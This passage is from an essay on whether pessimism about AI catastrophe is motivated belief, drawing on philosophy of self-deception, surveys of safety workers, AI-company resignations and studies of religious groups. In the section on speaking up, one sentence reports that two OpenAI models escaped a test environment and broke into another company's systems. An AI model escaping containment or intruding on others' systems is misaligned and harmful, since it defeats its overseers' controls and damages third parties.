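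Galeotti gives emotion a larger role. In her view, people react emotionally to threatening evidence before they weigh it. Evidence about something important to them may then seem ambiguous and distressing, especially if they doubt they could cope with the bad outcome. If the distress is strong enough, they may discount the hopeful evidence and believe what they fear.

AI seems to suit Galeotti's account well, because the evidence is ambiguous and hardly anyone could deal with the worst outcome. But the volunteers who waited for electric shocks also saw ambiguous patterns and could not prevent the shock, and on average they leaned towards thinking they were safe. A supporter of Galeotti could reply that the volunteers knew they could bear a brief shock. She would then need to say how helpless people must feel before fear overrides hope, because otherwise the account would fit whether people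 turned out hopeful or fearful.

A belief produced by fear alone is not motivated, although it can still be twisted self-deception. The costly-belief reply cannot rule out that AI pessimism is such a belief, or that it comes from some other error that serves no desire.

Some people in the AI safety community suspect that certain pessimists carry an old fear or pain unrelated to AI, and that predicting doom gives them something to attach it to. Someone who is miserable although his life is going well may find it more flattering to blame the fate of humanity than to consider that he might be depressed. Other pessimists reply that they recognise nothing like this in themselves. They add that it would be odd for childhood trauma to distort so many accomplished researchers' judgement about AI but leave their other work sound.

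That is a good answer to anyone who thinks old fears explain AI pessimism as a whole, but they may still explain some people's. A pessimist can't show that his belief is unmotivated by giving a strong argument for it, since people may accept and repeat a strong argument because it frightens them. Nor can a critic show that the pessimist is wrong by pointing to his fear, since a nervous passenger may be right that the engine is on fire.

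### Bracing and despair

People sometimes expect the worst so that it will hurt less if it happens. A student who tells herself that she has failed an exam will be less upset if she has, and delighted if she hasn't. Psychologists call it defensive pessimism when people set low expectations before an uncertain event and use them to manage anxiety and prepare. The people in the gambling experiment who leaned slightly away from expecting the gain they wanted may have been doing something similar.

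This motive doesn't apply easily to extinction, because nobody would be left to feel disappointed. The student also braces for only a week or two, but a pessimist may do so for decades, and the unhappiness could easily exceed any disappointment it spares him. Bracing makes more sense for smaller events along the way, such as the release of a new model or a vote on a safety law. A person who always expects bad news from such events protects himself from surprise, and may become gloomier about the final outcome as a result.

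Despair can also be comforting because it releases people from obligations. If AI is certain to kill everyone soon, there is no point in saving for old age, finishing a tedious degree or helping to prevent the disaster. Someone who feels guilty about doing too little could find relief in deciding that nothing would help. This would explain some of the very high estimates that vigilance can't. But it applies only to people who have given up. For many pessimists, the belief creates obligations, and they find it hard to take a holiday without wondering whether they should have spent the time on the cause. If they wanted to be free of duties, it would be much better for them to believe that AI was safe.

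### Whether anxiety is a cost or a cause

The costly-belief reply assumes that pessimism causes anxiety, but on several of these explanations the anxiety comes first. A survey by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano gives some evidence about the order. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they recruited 402 US residents through the online platform Prolific in June 2023. A randomly chosen group talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering the questions, and the others answered without talking to it first.

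In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who were lonelier or more neurotic, meaning more prone to anxiety and other unpleasant emotions over the long term, took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. People who were more agreeable, had better social health or were more at ease with technology took a more favourable view. The researchers wrote their own scale to measure attitudes to AI, including fears of catastrophe. They used a ten-question test to measure five personality traits, including neuroticism, and standard questionnaires for self-esteem, sociability, social competence and loneliness. The abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size, and even a reliable link can be too weak for us to infer much about any one person.

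The survey also probably included few committed pessimists, as most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". It measured something broader than AI pessimism, since someone can have an unfavourable view of AI because he expects to lose his job. *Attitudes towards AI*, another study of personality, has the same problem. It used a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm, so a person who merely dislikes chatbots might score much like one who expects extinction.

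Still, the link with neuroticism suggests that anxiety partly causes pessimism about AI. Neuroticism changes slowly in adults, and ChatGPT had been available for only about seven months when the survey took place, so anxiety is more likely to have led to negative views of AI than the other way round. Loneliness is harder to interpret, because something else, such as losing a job, could make a person both lonely and suspicious of new technology. The link with neuroticism also does not show that anxious people are the biased ones. If most people lean towards thinking themselves safe, as they did in the shock experiment, an anxious person might lean less and see the danger more accurately.

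If a person's anxiety came before their pessimism, much of it should not count as a cost of the belief. If a woman rated her everyday anxiety at 6 out of 10 before she heard any argument about AI, and rates it at 7 now that she expects a catastrophe, pessimism has raised her anxiety by only one point, however bad a 7 feels. Anxiety could even fall if the belief gave someone's vague dread a clear object and gave them something to do about it. Bengio's case is different, because by his own account he felt good about his work before he changed his mind and suffered afterwards. To find out which pattern is typical, researchers would need to measure people's mood before and after they became pessimists, and in some cases again after they changed their minds back.

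### What a testable charge must specify

With this many explanations available, a critic can always find one that fits. He can say that someone with a pleasant belief wanted it to be true, and that someone with an unpleasant one wanted to stay vigilant or to brace himself. He can also say that a pessimist who campaigns is keeping himself alert and that one who stays in bed is escaping his obligations. Since this charge can be made against any belief, it gives no reason to think that AI pessimists are more biased than anyone else. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen has made a related complaint about an evolutionary theory of self-deception, which he thinks covers so many different things that we can't tell whether they have anything in common.

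Critics can make the same sort of charge against optimists. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) examines a reluctance to face dark prospects about AI, and reports that it partly accounts for some people's positive attitudes. The researchers thought that people who dislike risk might show less of this reluctance, but found the two more or less unrelated. This result makes the study a better model for critics of pessimism, because it shows that researchers can state a claim about motives precisely enough for data to contradict it.

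The objection defeats the bare claim that pessimists must be getting something out of their belief, but not the accounts of Mele and the other philosophers, who start with someone whose evidence is thin and ask how he came to his belief. A critic of AI pessimism has to show that the evidence is thin before offering a motive. C. S. Lewis coined "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining his mistake.

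Mele proposes a hypothetical test for whether a belief is biased enough to count as self-deception. Impartial people of similar education and intelligence to the believer are given the evidence that was readily available to him, and they think about it for at least as long as he did. His belief is biased enough if those who reject it would significantly outnumber those who accept it. To count as impartial, they must not want the belief to be either true or false, fear one mistake more than the other, or have any emotional stake in the answer.

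Strangers in another city could judge the jealous husband's evidence impartially. It is hard to think of anyone who would be impartial about human extinction, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive. A researcher could disguise the subject, perhaps by describing an invented technology on another planet, but this would remove most of the technical evidence that informed pessimists rely on. It would be more practical to give the same material to people with different stakes, such as engineers at AI companies, safety researchers and forecasters who work in neither field. If their conclusions differed in line with their interests, motive would probably be affecting some of them, though the comparison would not show which. Mele accepts that people can legitimately disagree about where the weight of someone's evidence lies.

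A critic also has to say what the motive is, who has it, and what observation would count against the explanation. That observation is different for each explanation.

| Explanation | What drives the belief | What would count against it in a given pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Pears | Wanting to stay vigilant | He does nothing more about the danger after coming to believe in it |
| Barnes | Wanting to be less anxious | His anxiety rises when he becomes convinced, and stays high |
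| Mele | Fearing one mistake more than the other | He demands as much evidence for alarming claims as for reassuring ones |
| Nelkin | Wanting to hold the belief | He keeps it when it no longer brings him anything |
| Galeotti | Distress that affects how he reads evidence | He reads the evidence the same way when he is calm |
| Bracing | Wanting to soften bad news | He is no gloomier just before important news than at other times |
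| Despair | Wanting to be free of obligations | He takes on more obligations because of the belief |

None of these observations would be conclusive. A person might keep a belief out of habit long after the motive that produced it had gone. A motive can also be present without biasing anyone. José Luis Bermúdez asks why strong desires distort people's beliefs only sometimes, and he thinks that Mele's explanation, which appeals to how bad a mistake would be for the believer, is only part of the answer. Mele replies that we should not expect a complete explanation of every belief, because so many things influence what people think. That is reasonable, but it means that critics can speak only of tendencies. They would do better to compare groups who have seen similar evidence but have different motives than to diagnose individuals.

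Pessimists face the same limit. The example of the jealous husband shows that motive can produce a belief that is both unwelcome and costly, but not how often this happens. In the earlier illustration, a high net cost was a third as common among motivated beliefs as among unmotivated ones, so learning that a belief had a high net cost lowered the observer's estimate that it was motivated from 50 percent to 25 percent. If cases like the husband's are frequent enough to raise that ratio to two thirds, the estimate falls only to 40 percent.

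## What AI pessimism costs, and what offsets the cost

The second step of the costly-belief reply is that AI pessimism brings distress, ridicule and loss. Pessimists usually support it with examples of people who gave up a lot. The best-known recent example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026.

### Money

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they receive any stock to keep, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's valuation. He still holds stock in OpenAI, his previous employer, which has filed confidential paperwork to go public, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). That stock softens his loss, but it also gave him a reason to keep quiet, since OpenAI's value could fall if governments acted on his warnings.

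Coxon said that the money barely figured in his decision because his concerns were so serious, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). This weakens his case as support for the costly-belief reply. The reply's third step assumes that costs steer people away from motivated beliefs, but a cost has little influence on someone who barely considers it. The stock may also have been worth less to him than to other people, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade has less reason to care about money he might never spend.

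Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, risked much more when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to agree in writing never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose vested equity, according to a Vox investigation quoted by Futurism. Kokotajlo refused. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, he wrote that the equity he gave up would probably have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, with that equity included in the total.

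Kokotajlo may have kept his equity. On May 18, 2024, after Vox had published its findings, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never enforced the provision, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He also promised to change the agreement. If that promise covered Kokotajlo, his case shows what he was willing to give up, but not that his pessimism made him much poorer.

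Coxon and Kokotajlo could have kept their jobs and still been pessimists. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the probability that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 percent. Both said so publicly while working for those companies, The Free Press Journal reported. Coxon and Kokotajlo lost money, or risked losing it, because they also concluded that they should leave, and in Kokotajlo's case that he should stay free to criticise. A pessimist who thinks he can do more good from inside can keep his salary and stock.

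### Distress

Most of the evidence that pessimism is distressing comes from what pessimists say about themselves. Coxon described a persistent "feeling of impending doom" that didn't lift when he moved from training models to safety research, a week before he resigned. Bengio's account of his change of mind is similar. Spencer Greenberg's team also ran a small survey. Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, in an interview recorded in June 2026.

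Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression, but most found their work psychologically difficult, and the median respondent reported six problems. Among respondents, 68 percent had trouble switching off after work, 60 percent felt like impostors, 59 percent had experienced burnout, 56 percent felt guilty and 54 percent felt anxious or worried. Nearly half (45 percent) had considered cutting back or leaving.

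These figures show that the work is hard on people, but they don't show how much of the strain comes from expecting a catastrophe. The respondents included people who work on factory farming, who may be distressed without expecting human extinction. The most common problems also occur in many competitive jobs. Only 22 percent reported fear of death, which would probably be more common if dread of extinction were the main problem. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of postdoctoral researchers, 51 percent said they had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns, although that question was narrower than Greenberg's.

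Some people in the AI safety community suspect that their colleagues blame their stress on fear for humanity's future, because that is the more flattering explanation, when it comes from long hours and insecure jobs. Others answer that AI safety is much better funded than academia, so if people in both fields are equally unhappy, something other than job insecurity must explain part of the unhappiness in AI safety. But many AI safety jobs are fellowships that last only a few months, and the people who hold them may be as insecure as postdocs. A survey comparing pessimists and optimists in similar jobs would help to settle the question.

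The survey could also be wrong about how common distress is. Its figures would be too high if people who are struggling are more likely to answer questions about their mental health, and too low if those who found the subject unbearable have already left the field. And because it covers people who work on these problems, it is very weak evidence about pessimists who have the same beliefs without the comfort of doing something about them.

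### Ridicule and approval

The evidence of ridicule is anecdotal, but examples are easy to find. Trump spoke of a "hoax" and Sankar of a "doomsday cult". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called people with major concerns about AI "doomers" whose "misplaced sense of urgency reveals an extremely distorted view of reality", as Sherry reported in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Pessimists also meet quieter disapproval. Rodriguez mentioned friends and relatives who don't understand why people like her worry so much, or don't care enough to change how they live.

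How much this hurts depends on whose opinion the pessimist values. A young researcher who admires LeCun may find his contempt very painful. But if she lives and works among other pessimists, it may not hurt her at all, and her friends may even sympathise with her.

Pessimists who make sacrifices also receive approval. simeon_c described Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the agreement as a public service and suggested that funders give him money or "social reward", both to thank him and to encourage others. Another user argued that nobody who had signed such an agreement should lead an AI safety organisation, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of leading one. He has since become well known for his forecasts of how AI will develop. None of this suggests that he refused for the sake of his reputation. He told the same users that he was a bit scared of media attention, and he could hardly have counted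 on this outcome. But any tally of what he lost should also include the standing he gained.

Coxon received more attention than almost any pessimist before him. His post drew more than 150 million views within days, according to The Business Times. Senator Bernie Sanders and two current Anthropic employees agreed with his concerns, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Ng thinks attention on that scale draws people towards alarm. But Coxon couldn't have expected so much attention, and he already held the belief when it came.

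### Whether speaking up has become cheaper

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for protection for people who warn about AI's dangers. Eleven came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting 'Right to Warn'*. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees at AI companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Both companies expressed support for the letter.

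An employee who signs a letter alongside her chief executive is unlikely to get into trouble for it. But the two letters are hard to compare because they asked for different things. The first criticised AI companies for silencing their staff. The second asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing down AI research, in case the world needs them. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it didn't mention extinction. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this careful wording helped attract so many signatures. So an unknown number of the signatories are not AI pessimists.

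Most employees also did not sign. According to a count that Zvi reproduced, the signatories made up about 10 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never got round to it.

The public statements by Hubinger and Williams are better evidence that expressing pessimism has become less risky, since they gave explicit odds of extinction under their own names. But the letter came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. More people may have spoken up because they were more worried, not only because speaking had become safer.

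A few weeks after Coxon's resignation, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which suggests that some kinds of dissent may still put people's jobs at risk. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Wang had said publicly that she had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and that Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The three said that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. The company denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

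Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if the researchers are, their dismissal doesn't show that pessimism was already risky when they formed their beliefs. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said that OpenAI staff could previously raise safety concerns and disagree openly. If so, they had little reason to expect to be fired for speaking up. But they also said that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, so the risk may be higher for anyone who speaks up after them.

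### What pessimists gain

Step 2 of the reply is therefore true of some pessimists, but the costs vary greatly and are very small for many of them. To find the net cost, we must also subtract what pessimists gain from the belief, mainly income, standing, a sense of purpose and the company of like-minded people.

Income matters only for people who work on AI risk, and it should be compared with what they would otherwise earn. Pessimists point out that a machine-learning researcher at a safety charity could usually make far more at an AI company. Critics reply that this is true only of people with the right skills, and that a philosopher or a campaigner may never have had an alternative that well paid. Both are right about some people, since working on AI risk costs the researcher money even though the salary is good, but may leave the campaigner better off financially.

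Volunteers can get the other gains too. In her interview with Greenberg, Rodriguez said she had felt "a high" when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She thought she had learned something important that few people took seriously, and that she had a chance to help. She felt awkward about having enjoyed this, but therapists who treat people in the field told her it was common. Greenberg agreed and said that people find it very attractive to have special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world, and that the belief can give their lives meaning and connect them to a community.

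This is fairly good evidence that pessimism can bring rewards, because Rodriguez worries about existential risk herself and had no wish to discredit others who do. It also suggests that the rewards may come before the costs. According to the therapists, some people begin with a high and only later slip into a chronic, low-level state of emergency. If this is typical, many people become pessimists before they know how unpleasant it will be, so the unpleasantness can't have put them off.

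The community can also reduce the costs directly. If funders had compensated Kokotajlo as simeon_c proposed, his refusal to sign would have ended up costing him less. If people came to expect such compensation, they would expect to lose less money when deciding whether to refuse.

### What it costs to change one's mind

Pessimists often say that they would be delighted to be wrong. Violet Hour, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that being wrong could mean two things. A pessimist might learn that disaster will not happen, but that his evidence made it reasonable to expect one. Almost anyone would welcome that. Or he might learn that he never had good reason to expect disaster, which would be much harder to accept, especially if he prides himself on thinking clearly.

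Violet Hour noted that good news of this second kind might also make the pessimist's projects look less worthwhile and his community less effective. Another commenter replied that people sometimes stake their identity, reputation or career on a pessimistic belief, so they may consciously hope for good news and still resist it. Violet Hour did not think that pessimists make more mistakes than other people, and acknowledged that people have plenty of incentives to believe rosier conclusions.

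The comment offers an argument and some personal experience but no data. Still, it identifies a flaw in a common defence. When Bengio says he would like someone to convince him that we need not worry, he is describing his hopes for the world. We would learn more by asking how he would feel if he found that he had frightened people for years because of a bad argument. He faced a similar question when he decided that his life's work might have been harmful, and he changed his mind anyway.

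What a person would lose by giving up a belief (A in the formula for net cost) usually grows over time. Someone who became a pessimist last week and has told nobody would lose almost nothing. After ten years, he might lose his job, his marriage to another pessimist and the respect of most people he knows. At least one donor has tried to reduce this loss by giving a prominent pessimist enough money to feel free to change his mind. Optimists face the same difficulty, since an engineer who has spent ten years building AI systems would also find it painful to conclude that he shouldn't have.

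A cannot explain why anyone adopts the belief, because a person has nothing to abandon until he holds it. Only C − G matters while he is deciding whether to believe, and A matters as well once he believes.

### The same belief in two lives

Suppose two women both think that AI will probably cause human extinction, and both find the thought equally upsetting. One is an accountant in a small town where nobody shares her view. The other took a pay cut to work for an AI safety organisation in San Francisco, and most of her friends are pessimists. The scores below are invented, and one point always stands for the same amount of harm or benefit.

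| | Accountant | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6 | 6 |
| Lost standing and strained relationships | 3 | 1 |
| Lost income | 0 | 3 |
| **Total cost (C)** | **9** | **10** |
| Company, purpose and standing (G) | 1 | 8 |
| Cost less gain (C − G) | 8 | 2 |
| Price of giving the belief up (A) | 1 | 6 |
| **Net cost (C − G − A)** | **7** | **−4** |

The researcher has suffered more for her belief than the accountant has, and her sacrifices would make the more impressive story. But her belief now benefits her on balance, because she would be worse off if she gave it up. The costly-belief reply therefore fails for the researcher as she is today, though it works well for the accountant, who has almost nothing to gain from her pessimism.

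The researcher could still make a more limited reply. Before she joined the organisation, the hardships of pessimism slightly outweighed its rewards (C − G = 2), which is weak evidence that she didn't adopt it for those rewards, though not that she hasn't kept it for them. Even the claim about adoption could fail if she underestimated the distress or overestimated how much she would enjoy the company, because it depends on what she expected at the time.

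Real people have no such scores, and both women might disagree with the ones here. But the example shows why pessimists who are well known for their sacrifices are often poor evidence for the reply. They tend to be insiders, because insiders have jobs and equity to give up, and their community admires them for giving these up. The best evidence would come from little-known people like the accountant.

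### When mistakes are cheap

The economist Bryan Caplan's theory gives the reply its strongest support. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argued that people are "rationally irrational", meaning that they indulge comforting or flattering beliefs when being wrong does them little harm and think more carefully when it would hurt them personally.

His main example is voting. Suppose a foolish trade policy would cost each household $1,000, and a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Voting for the policy then has an expected cost to him of a hundredth of a cent. If he enjoys believing that foreigners are ruining the country, he has almost no selfish reason to check whether they are. When the same man buys a house, he checks the roof because a mistake might cost him tens of thousands of dollars.

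On Caplan's theory, careless optimism about AI is more likely than careless pessimism, other things being equal. As in Mele's account, an ordinary person loses more by wrongly expecting a catastrophe than by wrongly thinking AI safe. He therefore has a selfish reason to check his pessimism but hardly any to check his optimism. This argument is better than a list of hardships because it explains why costs should make a belief more reliable.

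But in Caplan's theory people weigh the cost of a mistake against the pleasure of the belief. The theory therefore favours the accountant, as the formula for net cost does, and makes bias in the researcher unsurprising. Some evidence also counts against the idea that people think better when mistakes cost them more. In the experiments on electric shocks and losses, larger bonuses for correct answers reduced wishful thinking only where people could get better evidence. Unlike a house buyer, who can inspect the roof, someone who worries about AI can't inspect systems that don't exist yet.

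Caplan likes to test beliefs by offering bets, because a bet makes a mistake expensive. Pessimists can't collect on a bet about extinction after it happens, so Caplan paid first. In 2017, he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

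The bet is a weak test of how seriously Yudkowsky had checked his belief. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to borrowing at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, so someone who wanted a loan might accept even if he thought the danger was small. The sum is also too small for either man to regret losing. A bet for most of Yudkowsky's savings would be a much better test.

### Professed beliefs and beliefs people act on

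The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), contrasts beliefs that guide what people do with beliefs they mostly just profess. In 2016 a rumour spread that powerful Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Many people said they believed it, but hardly any of them acted as if children were imprisoned there. Some left the restaurant a bad review online. One man took a rifle to the pizzeria to free the children, and Mercier thinks he stands out because he treated the rumour like something he had seen for himself.

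People who mostly profess a belief may be sincere, since they would say the same thing in private. But because they do so little about the belief, being wrong does them little harm, so they can adopt it for social reasons. Mercier's contrast therefore fits well with Caplan's theory, and it is a reason to look at what pessimists do.

A pessimist who still pays into a pension may sincerely believe what he says. If he puts the chance of catastrophe before he retires at 10 percent, he has a 90 percent chance of needing the money, and he would be foolish to stop saving. Someone who puts the chance at 99 percent and still saves as much as his neighbours is harder to understand, although he may be doing it from habit or to reassure his wife. Many pessimists do nothing about the danger because they can't think of anything useful to do.

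The most informative actions are those a person would regret if he turned out to be wrong. A signatory of "Pacing the Frontier" loses nothing if the tools for slowing down AI are never needed, and someone who takes a job in AI safety may not regret it either if the pay is decent and the colleagues are pleasant. But someone who gives up a career he loved, spends his retirement savings or decides against having children because he expects the world to end will have lost something he can't easily recover. Delaying children, though, can also be a career decision. Rodriguez mentioned people who do it because the next few years could be the most important of their careers, and an ambitious lawyer might do it for the same reason.

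By this standard, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign counts for more than Coxon's resignation, because Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of what his family had, while Coxon gave up stock he had not yet earned. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether refusing had been worth it. The accountant might meet the standard too, if she has stopped saving for her old age and has no friends who would praise her for it. Nobody knows how many pessimists are like her, since surveys measure how likely people think a catastrophe is and seldom cover what they have given up because of it.

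## How groups sustain costly beliefs

In the example of the two women, the safety researcher's friends made up for most of what she lost through her pessimism. Her losses and her friendships were scored as if they were unrelated. Some economists and anthropologists think they are connected, because a group can offer its members more if belonging to it requires sacrifice. If that is true of AI pessimists, the ridicule and sacrifice they cite as evidence that they have no motive for their belief may help make it rewarding.

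### Why a demanding group can be worth joining

In the summer of 1967, students from all over the United States moved into the Haight-Ashbury district of San Francisco, where they played music and gave away food, clothing and medical care. When they returned the next year, many other people came who didn't share their ideals and only wanted what was free, and the movement collapsed. *Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018) uses this story to introduce free riders, who enjoy what a group produces without contributing to it. Churches attract free riders too. A congregation whose members look after one another when they are ill will appeal to people who never visit the sick, and it can't easily tell in advance who they are.

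In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Iannaccone (1992) explained how apparently pointless demands can solve this problem. Suppose a church has 50 committed members who each give it 10 hours a week and 50 casual members who each give it 2. Nobody minds giving the hours, and every member gets one point of benefit for each hour the average member gives. The average is 6 hours, so everyone gets 6 points.

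The church then tells its members to wear odd clothes. This takes 3 points from each committed member, because they spend most of their time with one another. It takes 11 points from each casual member, because their jobs and friends are elsewhere, so they leave. The average contribution rises to 10 hours, and each remaining member now has 10 − 3 = 7 points, one more than before. A casual member who came back would have about 10 − 11 = −1, so he stays away. *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2008) describes the message to churchgoers as "fish or cut bait", meaning that they should commit or leave.

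Demands also change how the remaining members behave. A man whose clothes make strangers laugh enjoys himself less outside the church, so he spends more time inside it, which benefits the other members. Carvalho describes a laboratory test of both effects by Aimone and colleagues, who let people divide money between themselves and a group. Some groups taxed whatever a member invested privately. People chose to join these groups anyway and ended up better off, mainly because the tax kept out those who didn't intend to contribute.

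This complicates the formula for net cost, because raising the costs (C) can also raise the gains (G). In the church, raising C from 0 to 3 raised G from 6 to 10, so the net gain rose from 6 to 7 and membership became more attractive. An observer who saw only the clothes would have concluded that it had become less attractive.

But Iannaccone's model is about what people do. His churchgoers are rational and needn't deceive themselves. The model explains why someone might want to belong to a costly group, which could give them a motive to share its beliefs, but it does not show that this motive ever changes what they believe.

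Pessimism about AI may have discouraged less committed people from joining the group, as a dress code can. Someone who said in 2010 that machines might kill everyone could expect his colleagues to laugh, which would have put off people who only wanted clever friends. Carvalho allows that costs of this kind can emerge without anyone designing them.

In other ways the community looks unlike a strict church. Carvalho and Mark Koyama argue that religious groups impose stigmas where wages are low, because they want members' time, and relax them where wages are high, because they would rather have members' money. Machine-learning engineers are very well paid, so on this theory a community that can draw on their donations should try to look respectable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels or climate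 change learned to spread the message that AI could wipe out humanity. They did not have to give up anything first. But even strict groups sometimes ask little of newcomers, because people become more willing to contribute after taking part for a while.

Ridicule is also becoming a weaker filter. Within about two days of the news of Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). If ridicule had been keeping out the half-hearted, the community should now attract more people who contribute little, and longstanding members should find it less rewarding, as the students did in San Francisco. If this doesn't happen, ridicule probably wasn't holding the group together.

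### American communes

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) is the best-known historical test of these ideas. Sosis and Bressler collected records of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States and counted the rituals and restrictions each imposed, such as bans on alcohol or meat and limits on contact with outsiders. They checked whether the more demanding communes lasted longer. Survival is a reasonable measure of cooperation, since a commune whose members won't work for one another soon fails.

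The religious communes demanded more of their members than the secular ones and lasted much longer. Religious communes that demanded more also tended to outlast those that demanded less, but the number of demands made no clear difference to how long secular communes lasted.

AI pessimism is a secular belief, so this result counts against critics who assume that sacrifice must hold pessimists together as it does a sect. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offer one explanation for the difference. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad year on the farm doesn't show that they chose wrongly. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and leave if they don't get it.

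Like the secular members, AI pessimists get rewards from the group in this life, such as friends and a sense of purpose. But their belief is closer to the religious members' beliefs, because a year without catastrophe can't show that one will never come. We can't tell from Sosis and Bressler's communes which resemblance matters more.

The study also can't show that the demands caused the communes to survive. Devoted founders may have both attracted devoted followers and written stricter rules, in which case their communes might have lasted just as long without the rules. And a commune that survives for decades has more time to add rules.

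In *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) show how much comparisons of religious and secular communes can change when researchers control for other differences. They cite an earlier study of 143 communes in which 63 percent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones. Most earlier studies had simply compared the two groups. Bader and colleagues took 454 modern communes from a directory published in 1995 and checked which still existed in 2000. Once they controlled for other factors, religion had no significant direct effect on survival. Communes that were larger, were older or owned their land survived more often. The researchers also recorded whether a commune charged a joining fee or made members share their income, but they don't list either among the factors that mattered.

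This is a serious but not decisive challenge to the idea that cost preserves groups. The communes had chosen to appear in the directory, and they ranged from Christian farms to vegetarians sharing a city loft. The directory left out two of the most demanding kinds of community in the country, traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian sect. Five years is also a short time to see what makes a group last, especially since many of the weakest had probably failed before 1995.

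### Friends first, beliefs later

Studies of communes look at why groups survive, but critics of AI pessimism mostly want to know why individuals join. The most relevant evidence on joining comes from research on the new religions that alarmed American parents in the 1960s and 1970s, which Iannaccone (2006) reviews in *The Market for Martyrs*.

In the mid-1960s, John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied the first American members of the Unification Church, often called the Moonies, when there were only about a dozen of them. The first three converts had been neighbours who befriended the church's missionary, Young Oon Kim, after she rented a room from one of them. Some of their husbands joined next, and then friends from the husbands' work. Kim's lectures and press releases won no converts. People who liked the doctrines almost never joined if they had close friends outside the group who disapproved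 of it. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other movements.

The converts, however, said they had joined because the truth of the church's scripture was irresistible. But Lofland and Stark had met them before they converted, when most of them found their new friends' beliefs rather odd. Iannaccone concludes that people usually become involved before they believe, and then revise their account of how it happened.

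This is awkward for pessimists, who generally say that arguments convinced them. They would probably say so even if their friends had persuaded them instead. Bengio's account is less open to this doubt than most, because he published it within months of changing his mind. Someone who moved into a house full of pessimists at 22 and found the arguments compelling by 23 can't so easily tell what persuaded him.

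Friendship also makes it hard to leave a group. Bader and colleagues cite Benjamin Zablocki's research on communes, in which the best predictor of whether a member would leave was how much love the other members felt for him. In the formula for net cost, the loss of friends is part of A, which is what a person loses by giving the belief up. Friendship may do more to keep people in a group than any sacrifice they made on joining.

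But friends also pass on good arguments. Hardly anyone reads technical papers about AI risk without first hearing of them from someone, so we should expect the belief to spread between friends even if it is well founded. Someone living through a cholera outbreak may also learn from a neighbour that the water is bad. To show that friendship biases people, a critic would need evidence that they accept these arguments from friends more readily than the arguments warrant.

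The same research also supports critics less than they might expect. Psychologists who looked for unusual anxiety, personality disorders or poor social skills among converts did not find them. The typical convert was young, healthy and well educated. Social pressure was not very effective. Eileen Barker found that fewer than one in 200 people who visited a Unification Church centre were still in the movement two years later. When Sankar calls AI pessimism a "doomsday cult", he presumably means that its followers have lost their reason, but most scholars of cults rejected that explanation of why people join decades ago.

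### Beliefs as signs of loyalty

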